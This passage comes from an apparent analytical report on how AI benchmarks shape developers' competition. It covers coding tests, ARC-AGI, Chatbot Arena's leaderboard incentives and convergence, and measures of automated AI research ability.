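Customer demand and benchmarks are hard to separate completely, because AI developers use the scores to sell their models. Anthropic's sales page *The best AI for developers* listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% first among its selling points, choosing the score from the more elaborate setup. Demand for coding tools also does not determine what kind of coding a model should practise. Some of the training environments that Barber and Denain describe closely resemble SWE-bench Verified. Work in this format is easy to grade automatically, while the qualities METR's reviewers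 cared about are not. Demand better explains why all three companies invested in coding, but the benchmark may have influenced which parts of a programmer's job their models learned first.

### The tests that followed

Terminal-Bench was already a shared test before SWE-bench Verified fell out of favor. The three November 2025 models scored 54.2% (Gemini 3 Pro), 58.1% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) and 59.3% (Claude Opus 4.5, as reported by TechInformed) on version 2.0, though Google and OpenAI used different scaffolds.

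Version 3.0 was out by the middle of 2026, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led on it with 43.5%. The article also gives results from CursorBench, Cursor's own test, so at least one large customer had by then turned its requirements into a benchmark. The SWE-bench team had also moved on to new benchmarks, releasing CodeClash in November 2025 and, in May 2026, ProgramBench, in which models must write whole programs from scratch.

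In late 2026 the coding part of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* consists of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. FrontierCode's tasks also involve changing open-source projects, but they are private, which makes contamination less likely. The grader combines tests with an AI judge that follows a written list of requirements, and a model that fails any essential check gets no credit. This grading assesses the quality of the code to some extent, as well as whether it runs.

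Developers have thus moved to some of the same tests, but not entirely by choice. Artificial Analysis runs its tests on everyone's models, so a company is ranked even if it would not have picked FrontierCode for its own announcement. The shared tests also change faster now. SWE-bench Verified remained in use for about 18 months, while Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 4.0 in about a year.

The new tests are also much smaller, with 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 and 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of chance variation between attempts but not of which tasks were chosen. For two models that score about 50%, the gap would have to exceed roughly 12 points on FrontierCode and 17 on Terminal-Bench to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Comparing the models task by task could detect smaller gaps.

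## ARC-AGI: a test designed to redirect research

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured squares. Its makers wanted researchers to put less effort into ever-larger models and more into systems that can learn something new. Almost nobody needs a model to solve these puzzles, so if companies work on them, the test itself is a more likely reason than customer demand. Developers of coding models, by contrast, had paying customers before SWE-bench Verified existed.

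### Puzzles that nobody can study for

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. A model may do well on an ordinary exam because its training data contained thousands of similar questions, and Chollet did not count that as general intelligence. He defined a general system as one that learns new skills efficiently and solves problems it was not designed or trained to solve.

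Each task has a different rule, which the solver has to infer from a few pairs of input and output grids and then apply to a new input. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about a program for solving such puzzles, illustrates the format with an easy training task. Every red square in the input gains four yellow squares in the output, one touching each corner. Every blue square gains four orange ones, directly above, below, left and right of it, and squares of other colours stay as they are. A red square in row 3, column 3 of the test grid therefore needs yellow squares in columns 2 and 4 of rows 2 and 4. The solver has two attempts, and a single wrong square makes an answer wrong.

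The puzzles rely only on ideas that children usually grasp by age four, such as simple counting and what an object is. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public tasks.

That version had 800 public tasks and 200 hidden ones. The organisers use 100 of the hidden tasks, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies that run those models could in principle see them. The other 100 are private and stay on the contest's own computers.

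### A contest for cheap, open methods

In the first public contest, in 2020, the best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024 the record was only 33%. Chollet and Mike Knoop blamed the slow progress on the field's focus on scaling up deep learning, and in June 2024 they launched the ARC Prize to encourage other ideas.

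The ARC-AGI competition offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. An entry had to finish within 12 hours on one graphics processor without internet access, which ruled out the large commercial models and limited computing costs to about $10. Winners also had to publish their code, because the leading companies had mostly stopped publishing their research. A team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but did not publish its code, so it could not claim a prize. A separate leaderboard let entrants use commercial models and spend up to $10,000.

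### From o3 to ARC-AGI-2

Commercial models did badly on the semi-private tasks for most of 2024. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, GPT-4o 5% and Gemini 1.5 4.5%. On 20 December, OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. At least two people had solved each task, but the leading models scored under 5% at first, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI services firm.

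| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3 preview | 1 | 75.7% | Up to $20 |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | 1 | 87.5% | Up to $3,440 |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 2 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Nov 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 2 | 54% | $31 |

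The o3 costs are rough upper limits. They divide the $10,000 by the 500 tasks on that leaderboard and assume that cost rises in proportion to computing. The Opus 4.5 figures come from Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026*, and the other ARC-AGI-2 figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026). The contest score is for private tasks, and the other scores are for semi-private ones.

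OpenAI's rivals took 11 months to match its o3 preview on the first version of ARC-AGI, which Claude Opus 4.5 did in November 2025 with a score of 80%. DeepSeek and Moonshot had needed only 130 days to match o1 on AIME. But the o3 preview was not on sale, and rivals may have seen little point in spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to match its higher score.

They were much closer on ARC-AGI-2. Google announced a score of 31% on 18 November 2025, Anthropic announced 37.6% six days later, and OpenAI announced 52.9% for GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This was a synchronized gain, though the exact dates depended on when each company launched its model. With 120 tasks, the difference between Google's score and Anthropic's has a standard error of about six points, so chance could explain it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 68.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1%.

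### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as those people did. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that later levels count for more. If the levels of a six-level game are weighted 1 to 6, a model that solves only the first can get at most 1/21 of the credit, or 4.8%.

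| 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

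Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports the March scores, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the December scores. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays in the spring for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A common failure was to identify correctly what one action did but misunderstand the game as a whole.

The two columns differ mainly in what the model can retain. With the standard scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

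In September the organisers tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard scaffold and with OpenAI's features. The whole test cost about $26,000 the first way and $19,000 the second, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its launch announcement (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's features explain only part of that score, despite the title of Constantin's (2026) *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times what GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with it two months earlier.

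The setup also affects how far apart the developers seem to be. In December their standard scores ranged from 49.8% to 81.2%, but when OpenAI and Google used their own features, their scores were only 2.5 points apart and near the maximum. With either setup, three companies whose models had scored below 0.4% in March made large gains by December.

### Who changed direction

The prize influenced independent researchers. The 2024 contest drew 1,430 teams and 47 papers, while the two 2026 contests drew 8,466 teams and 708 papers. The prize also spread a technique called test-time training, which Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had used on the puzzles in 2023. For each new puzzle, the program makes altered copies of the example grids, briefly trains a language model on them, and has it predict the answer. The winning team in 2024 scored 53.5% with this technique, while no language model that predicted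 grids directly scored above 11% without it.

Other researchers built systems that were far smaller and cheaper to run than the leading developers' models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that took an hour and a half to train. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system without a neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $0.000035 each.

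There is less evidence that ARC-AGI redirected the large developers' research. In 2024 the organisers had heard of seven start-ups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and said several large corporate laboratories had begun internal projects. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores. But their gains came mostly from reasoning models, which were also improving quickly at mathematics and programming. OpenAI announced o1 only three months after the ARC Prize began, so it must have started that research earlier. In their 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues attribute both the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 olympiad gold medals to the same kind of system.

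That report calls the successful methods "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves an answer using feedback. The label covers training a network on one puzzle, evolving computer programs and writing out a long chain of reasoning. These are very different lines of research, so the shared name makes contest entrants and companies look more alike than they were.

By late 2026, some entrants were using the companies' approach. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes running Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, within the contest's limits. On four graphics processors, it could generate about 21 million tokens (pieces of text) in 12 hours, or about 62,000 per test grid. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize gave its first mid-year award to Tufa Labs for a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

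Better open models may therefore explain part of the rise in the ARC-AGI-2 contest's winning score, from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who won, and three other teams passed 85% with open code on limited hardware. In January, Chollet and colleagues still thought that matching people's efficiency would take new scientific ideas.

ARC Prize says that its earlier tests "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs. They certainly tracked them, but the leap in reasoning had already appeared in AIME results three months before o3's ARC result. The contest seems to have redirected many small teams, while the large developers got past each version of the test through general progress.

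### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping a task private prevents the usual kind of leak, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. OpenAI said it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since Chollet published those tasks partly so that systems could learn the basic ideas from them. Contest teams went further, and one collection used in 2024 contained 400,000 artificial puzzles.

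The organisers later found a more indirect sign in a leading model's written reasoning. Their test presents each grid as numbers and does not mention colours, yet the model used the correct ARC colour for each number, such as green for 3. It had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material during training, so the puzzles were no longer as unfamiliar to it as Chollet had intended. This does not prove that it had memorised any answers, because the hidden tasks follow new rules.

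### Paying for a benchmark to steer developers

Over three years the organisers offered about $4 million in prizes, which is tiny compared with what the leading companies spend on research. A 2026 proposal would have governments influence developers in a similar way. According to the proposal, a country that spent a billion dollars on its own model would still be far behind the leaders, but for a few million it could write a hard test of a skill it cares about, and the companies would pay to improve that skill in their models.

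The proposal's main example is a set of 3,000 medical questions in French. It would cost perhaps $10–20 million to build and $2–3 million a year to maintain. France would require a minimum score before a company could sell its model for clinical use. Every company that wanted the French market would have to pass by the same date, so their scores could rise at the same time.

The evidence that a test alone attracts this investment is weak. Supporters cite the rise in MMLU scores from 43.9% to more than 92%, but models were getting larger and better anyway. They also cite a science test in Hausa, a West African language, on which OpenAI's score rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o. But researchers wrote that test to evaluate GPT-4o, so it can hardly have guided the model's training. Requiring a minimum score gives companies a stronger incentive, provided the market is large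 enough to justify the work.

Even then, a sponsor may pay for a skill and get only a higher score. When the ARC organisers combined all the entries from 2020, brute-force search solved 49% of the private tasks, although none of those programs could learn new skills in the way Chollet meant. Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points without changing the model, at 38 times the cost per task. The Decoder made the same complaint in the title of its 2025 article, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. This all happened even though ARC has hidden tasks, cost limits and regular new versions, which is more protection than most sponsors would provide.

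The problem is especially serious for ARC-AGI because Chollet meant it to measure how well a system copes without preparation. Preparation would be less of a problem for a health ministry's test, because a model trained on thousands of French medical cases has learned some French medicine, and a scaffold that looks up the right guideline would help doctors too. But a company could still train its model for exam questions and neglect patients who describe their symptoms badly. Wohnig and colleagues also warn that outsiders cannot check how the owner of a private test chose its questions. If the ministry combined several tests into one score, its choice of weights would also affect where companies invested.

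A sponsor could check whether higher scores reflected better medical ability by commissioning a second, secret set of cases in a different format. If scores on the announced test rose by 20 points in a year, a rise of 18 points on the second set would suggest that models had become better at medicine, while a rise of three would suggest that developers had mostly prepared them for the announced test.

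## Chatbot Arena: does competing for votes make developers alike?

Users of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write their own requests and vote between two models' answers, without an answer key. A model's rating therefore depends on its rivals as well as on its own answers. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading models' ratings became much closer. The developers kept different strengths, though these differences have recently shrunk.

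### How votes become ratings

Users don't see the models' names when they vote. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model a single quality score and assumes that the difference between two AI models' scores determines how often one beats the other. Arena then rescales the scores to the range of Elo ratings used in chess (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, *Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

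On this scale, a model with a lead of *d* points over a rival wins a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them. For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the share is 1/1.56, or 64%. The top models' scores are closer together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

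A single score works well if people broadly agree on what makes a good answer. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of users who disagree. Sixty percent of them rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Arena's method would put F last, even though it is the favourite of 40% of users. If F's developer cared only about its rating, it would do better to copy A. F would then win half its votes against A and 60% against each of the other four models. This would raise its average win rate from 40% to 58%, but 40% of users would lose their favourite model.

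### How developers aimed at the leaderboard

Developers take the Chatbot Arena ranking seriously, as Sam Altman's "Code Red" memo showed. Haghtalab and colleagues note that investors valued the company behind the ranking at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let a few developers, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, privately test many unreleased models and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before launching Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

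That model was different from the one Meta released for general use. According to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), Meta's materials described the Arena entry as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". Researchers who compared the two found that the Arena version wrote longer, more polished answers and used more emojis.

Testing many variants can raise a developer's rating even if the variants are all equally good. If 27 identical variants each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true level. If those votes count towards that variant's public rating, it starts with that advantage. If the variants differ in style, the developer also learns which style voters prefer. Several companies testing variants this way could end up with models that give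 similarly long and cheerful answers but are no more alike in mathematics or coding.

Arena's votes are also useful training data, and developers received very unequal amounts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers therefore shared a target, but a few had far more data to train on. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer that believed Arena was showing its model to users too rarely. Arena has published a response to the criticism.

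A developer can also gain by openly entering the same model more than once. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and saw one finish several places above the other. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky rating. Adding a copy also changes the competition for everyone else, but they prove that this change is small when each pair of models receives many votes. Copying therefore helps a developer whose model has a real chance of coming first but isn't certain to.

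The proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes produce a different order, all the affected models receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,510 and copy 2 scores 1,490, the developer's best result is 1,510. If the scores are reversed, both copies get 1,490. In both cases the developer's best result is copy 1's score, so entering the second copy adds nothing.

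These tactics can change a model's rank without changing its abilities. They also fill the top places with near-duplicate models from the same few companies, so the leaderboard may contain fewer real competitors than it appears to.

### A contest over several skills

To study how competition affects what developers build, Raman and colleagues describe it as a game. Each of *N* developers decides how much to invest in each of several skills, and developer *i* tries to maximise

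*uᵢ* = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σⱼ Σₖ *wₖ* σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − *c*(*sᵢ*)

Here θᵢₖ is how good developer *i*'s model is at skill *k*, and σ turns a lead over rival *j* into a probability of winning a vote, much as the Elo formula does. The weights *wₖ* give the importance of each skill and add to 1. Summing over skills and averaging over rivals gives the developer's overall win rate. The cost of its total investment *sᵢ* is *c*(*sᵢ*).

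Each developer also has a production function, which determines how much ability it gets from a given investment. A company with good coding data and experienced engineers gets more coding ability for its money than one without them. Raman and colleagues do not assume that any developer is trying to raise its Arena rating, and the same formula could describe companies competing for customers who compare their products.

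Two developers with the same production function face the same decision, because the weights and the other rivals are also the same for both. Raman and colleagues prove that the contest then has an equilibrium in which both make the same investments and their models have identical profiles. (In an equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing only its own investments.) Nearly identical production functions lead to nearly identical profiles, as long as small changes in incentives do not cause large changes in investment.

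Developers with different production functions may specialise. In the simplest example there are two developers and two equally weighted skills, which we can call mathematics and writing. An investment of *x* gives developer 1 an ability of log(1 + *x*) in mathematics but only a quarter as much in writing. Developer 2 has the opposite advantage. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, measured on the same scale as the win rate. Suppose each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. Developer 1's position is then:

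| | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ability | 0.69 | 0 |
| Its rival's ability | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chance of winning a vote | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rise in that chance per unit of extra ability | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Extra ability per unit of further investment | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Gain in overall win rate per unit of further investment | 1/18 | 1/36 |
| Cost per unit of investment | 1/18 | 1/18 |

The gain in overall win rate is the product of the two rows above it and the skill's weight of one half. In mathematics this gain equals the cost, so developer 1 has no reason to invest more or less. In writing the gain is only half the cost, so developer 1 does not invest there. The same holds for developer 2 with the skills swapped, so both keep specialising.

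An extra unit of ability is worth 2/9 in either skill, so the developers specialise only because each finds one skill harder to improve. If developer 1 were more than half as productive in writing as in mathematics, it would invest in both. If both developers were fully productive in both skills, they would each invest 1.25 units in each skill and their models would be identical. Each developer would then invest 2.5 units in total instead of one and still win only half the votes.

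Developers with very different production functions can also build models with almost the same profile of relative strengths. In another of Raman and colleagues' examples, there are two ways to spend money, which might be buying expert-written solutions and running more reinforcement learning. One skill has 65% of the weight. The second kind of spending mainly improves that skill for developer 1, and the first kind does for developer 2. Each developer spends its whole budget on the kind that works for it. Developer 1's model ends up with abilities of 0.022 and 0.326, and developer 2's with 0.021 and 0.292, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.99999.

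This result depends heavily on how much each skill counts. If both skills counted equally in the same example, developer 2 would split its money between the two kinds of spending, and the similarity would fall to about 0.89. Whoever runs a leaderboard can therefore make competitors more alike by giving one skill most of the weight.

### When winning votes rewards sameness

Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, are more pessimistic about competition for votes. In their model, users choose among several AI models for each task and usually pick the best one. A newcomer has a fixed amount of quality to divide among the tasks.

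Suppose there are two tasks, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each, and the newcomer has 12 points to divide between them. If it puts six points into each task, it wins 73% of the choices. If it puts all 12 into one task, it wins nearly every choice there and almost none on the other, for an average of 50%. A newcomer competing for votes will therefore split its points evenly. Users would be better off if it specialized, because they could use it for one task and the existing model for the other, and get an average quality of 8.5 instead of 5.7.

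Donahue and Raghavan prove that any sufficiently strong newcomer will aim for the same win rate on every task. Against a single existing model, it therefore leads by the same margin everywhere, which gives it the same profile of strengths and weaknesses as its rival. A weak newcomer does better by specialising. With only eight points to divide, it wins 48% of choices that way, compared with 27% by splitting the points evenly.

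They also consider two established developers that are deciding what to improve next. A small improvement changes the most votes on tasks where the two are closest. If users divide evenly on one task and 80–20 on another, a little extra quality brings about 1.6 times as many new votes on the first. This is true for both developers, so both work on the same task. Both improve together, so neither wins any votes from the other, though users get better answers.

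Donahue and Raghavan propose multiplying each win by the quality of the winning answer. This would reward a developer for being excellent at something rather than slightly ahead at everything. Besides choosing between answers, voters would have to rate them, perhaps with one to five stars, and people often give inaccurate ratings.

A specialist and a generalist differ much less when quality has a ceiling. Donahue and Raghavan used scores from a real benchmark with 13 tasks, each worth at most 10 points, and gave a newcomer 120 points to divide among them. The newcomer would win the most votes by scoring between 6.06 and 10 on every task. It would benefit users most by scoring 10 on 12 tasks and declining the thirteenth, so even the specialist would be very broad.

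The two theories agree about how votes reward improvement, but Donahue and Raghavan assume a developer can move quality from one task to another without loss, while Raman and colleagues allow each developer to be better at improving some skills than others. Whether competition for votes makes developers alike therefore depends largely on how similar they already are, and shared suppliers of training environments make them more similar.

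Companies can also become alike because one very good option appears. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) studies platforms that choose which AI model to offer their users. In one example, when a model that is strong across the board is added, both platforms offer it, and users with minority tastes are worse off. The ImageNet teams converged in a similar way after AlexNet.

### Competing for rank

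A developer may care more about its model's rank than its win rate. One extra Elo point raises a model's chance of winning a vote against an equally rated model by only 0.14 percentage points. But if that point moves the model from second place to first, the company can advertise it as the top-rated model on the leaderboard.

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study a contest of this kind. Each developer's model has an underlying ability, and the developer can pay to train it specifically for the test. Suppose nobody is doing so, first place is worth 10 units more than second, and the second-placed developer can overtake the leader by spending 2 units on this training. It will spend them, which gives the former leader a reason to respond, and so on.

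Chen and colleagues prove that developers' choices about how much to train for the test are not stable if any developer can overtake the one just above it for less than the higher place is worth. In any stable outcome, no developer does extra training for the test, and the models rank in order of ability. Overtaking takes the least extra training when scores are close, so a crowded leaderboard gives developers more reason to train for the test. Several companies' scores may then rise together with little improvement outside the test.

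Chen and colleagues suggest that organisers give every model the same practice before testing it. They tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared practice, one model would need only 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, to overtake another. After every model had practised for 3,000 steps, it would need 384,668 extra steps. Chen and colleagues extrapolated that last figure from fitted curves, because their experiment covered only 3,000 steps.

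The remedy would be hard to use on Arena. Companies would have to let Arena train their closed models, and there is no fixed set of tasks to train them on because users can ask about anything.

### What the ratings show

Raman and colleagues analysed Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Overall performance converged. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

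Multiple entries from the same companies and growth in the number of models could explain part of this, since the 50th of 300 models will usually be nearer the top than the 50th of 100. But the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also rose, to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the number within 200 points rose to 1.4 times its earlier level.

Use of the models also became less concentrated among a few developers. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure equals the actual number when all developers have equal shares and is lower when a few dominate. For example, three developers with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% count as about 1.5. The increase doesn't show that the models have different strengths, because customers might also spread their business among interchangeable models,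 perhaps to get a lower price.

Raman and colleagues compared the capability profiles of each developer's best model across eight Arena categories, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following. They removed overall strength and category averages, then measured how similar the remaining deviations were. The average cosine similarity between two developers was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they randomly shuffled the developers within each category. They conclude that there is little evidence of a profile common to all developers.

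But that average is weak evidence against a monoculture. Subtracting the category averages removes what the developers have in common and forces the deviations in each category to add up to zero. With 20 developers whose deviations are similar in size, this alone makes the average similarity about −1/19, or −0.05, whether their profiles are nearly identical or very different.

The size of the deviations is more informative, because in a perfect monoculture they would all be zero. They grew at first and then shrank, both among the 14 developers present throughout and in the full group. Developers therefore became less specialised later in the period. Part of the decline may have occurred because voters found it harder to tell strong models apart, which would shrink all rating differences.

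Some differences have lasted, with 29 of 104 developer-category combinations staying on the same side of the average in every quarter. Anthropic was always weaker in English than its overall level would suggest, and Cohere was always stronger in creative writing. If the side had been random each quarter, we would expect fewer than one such combination, though some persistence is likely when the same model remains a company's best for several quarters.

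Some developers' models also have similar strengths and weaknesses. Google's and Meta's models are relatively good at creative writing and long conversations but relatively weak at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are relatively good at following instructions and handling longer requests. Models with similar overall ratings can therefore have different strengths, as models with near-tied scores on SWE-bench Verified did.

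### Why developers catch up

Raman and colleagues also examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, they compared the old model's gap to the best rival with the new model's improvement. A gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

The calculation accounts for each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category, so the 4.8 points describe what happens when a developer falls further behind than usual. Developers can catch up in this way and still have lasting differences in their strengths. For example, a company can recover from an unusually bad result in mathematics but remain weaker at mathematics than its rivals.

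Noise in the ratings could produce the same pattern. Suppose chance variation in the votes lowers an old model's rating by 10 points. Its gap to the best rival then looks 10 points too large, and so does the improvement when a new model replaces it. Large gaps would go with large improvements even if no developer were catching up.

Raman and colleagues first used Arena's own estimates of the error in each rating to subtract the effect of noise, which reduced the predicted improvement only from 4.87 points to 4.80. Then they randomly split 116,257 individual votes from April to July 2025 in half and calculated separate ratings for the same models from each half, so any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be noise. Averaged over 20 random splits, noise produced a false catch-up effect of about one point for every 10 points of gap. This is only about a fifth of the effect in the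 real data, although these votes covered just three of the eight categories.

The effect also appeared in both years, at 4.6 points for releases in 2025 and 8.5 points for those in 2026. Measuring the gap to the second-best rival instead of the best gave about the same result.

These checks rule out luck in the voting as the main explanation, but not real variation in quality from one model to the next. If a developer releases a model that is unusually poor at creative writing, its next one will probably be better, even if the developer ignores its rivals.

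Another calculation by Raman and colleagues makes it look less likely that developers were reacting to rivals. A gap can be large because the developer's old model was weak or because its best rival was strong. If developers were responding to each other, a stronger rival should predict a better new model. Instead, a rival 10 points stronger predicted a new model 0.8 points weaker (95% confidence interval about 3.1 points weaker to 1.5 points stronger). Developers mostly improved where their own previous model had been weak. Arena's category rankings may have helped them find those weaknesses, but customer complaints or internal tests could also have done so.

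Raman and colleagues could not isolate the effect of evaluation, because competition and model development change together. All eight categories were also on the leaderboard from 2024 onwards, so there is no unranked skill for comparison. Arena has 20 other categories that lack consistent data for the whole period. If Arena introduced some of them partway through, it could use old votes to calculate how models would have ranked before each category became public, and check whether developers began to improve faster afterwards.

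## Automated AI research: internal measures and a proposed common yardstick

Developers can look up their rivals' scores in mathematics, coding and conversation, but they can see much less about AI research, the skill most likely to decide a race between them. A few public tests of it exist, but companies seldom mention them when they launch a model, and their internal figures measure different things. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that every developer could share, as a limit on progress rather than a target.

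### Public tests of research ability

Three tests from 2024 and 2025 cover different parts of a researcher's job. OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. In its PaperBench, a model must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. Given two hours per problem, the best AI agents of late 2024 scored four times as high as human experts. The experts improved more with extra time and were narrowly ahead at eight hours.

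METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR first records how long skilled people take over each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a *k* of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If *k* were 0.5 instead, it would complete 67% and 33%. Two models with the same horizon can therefore suit different work.

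Time horizons are useful for studying races between developers because they let us express the gap between two models as a length of time. If horizons double every five months, a developer whose model has half the leader's horizon is five months behind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models. The acceleration looks more like the effect of a new training method than of a new test.

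The estimates get less reliable as models improve. A test can measure a 17-hour horizon accurately only if it has many tasks that take people longer than that. Timing five experts on a 40-hour task at $100 an hour would cost $20,000. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

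None of these tests was among the 15 that Baack and colleagues found most often in 2025 launch announcements. Companies mostly reported such results in their safety documents, where they also chose different tests from one another. OpenAI reported MLE-bench and PaperBench, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, and Anthropic relied largely on research tasks it had written itself.

A high score in a safety document is also awkward for the developer. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that the leading developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its dangerous abilities stay below some level. A high score on a research test may oblige them to add safeguards before release. They may therefore have little reason to compete publicly for the top score, even if they badly want their models to have the skill.

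### What each company measures for itself

OpenAI has published the most. In its September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

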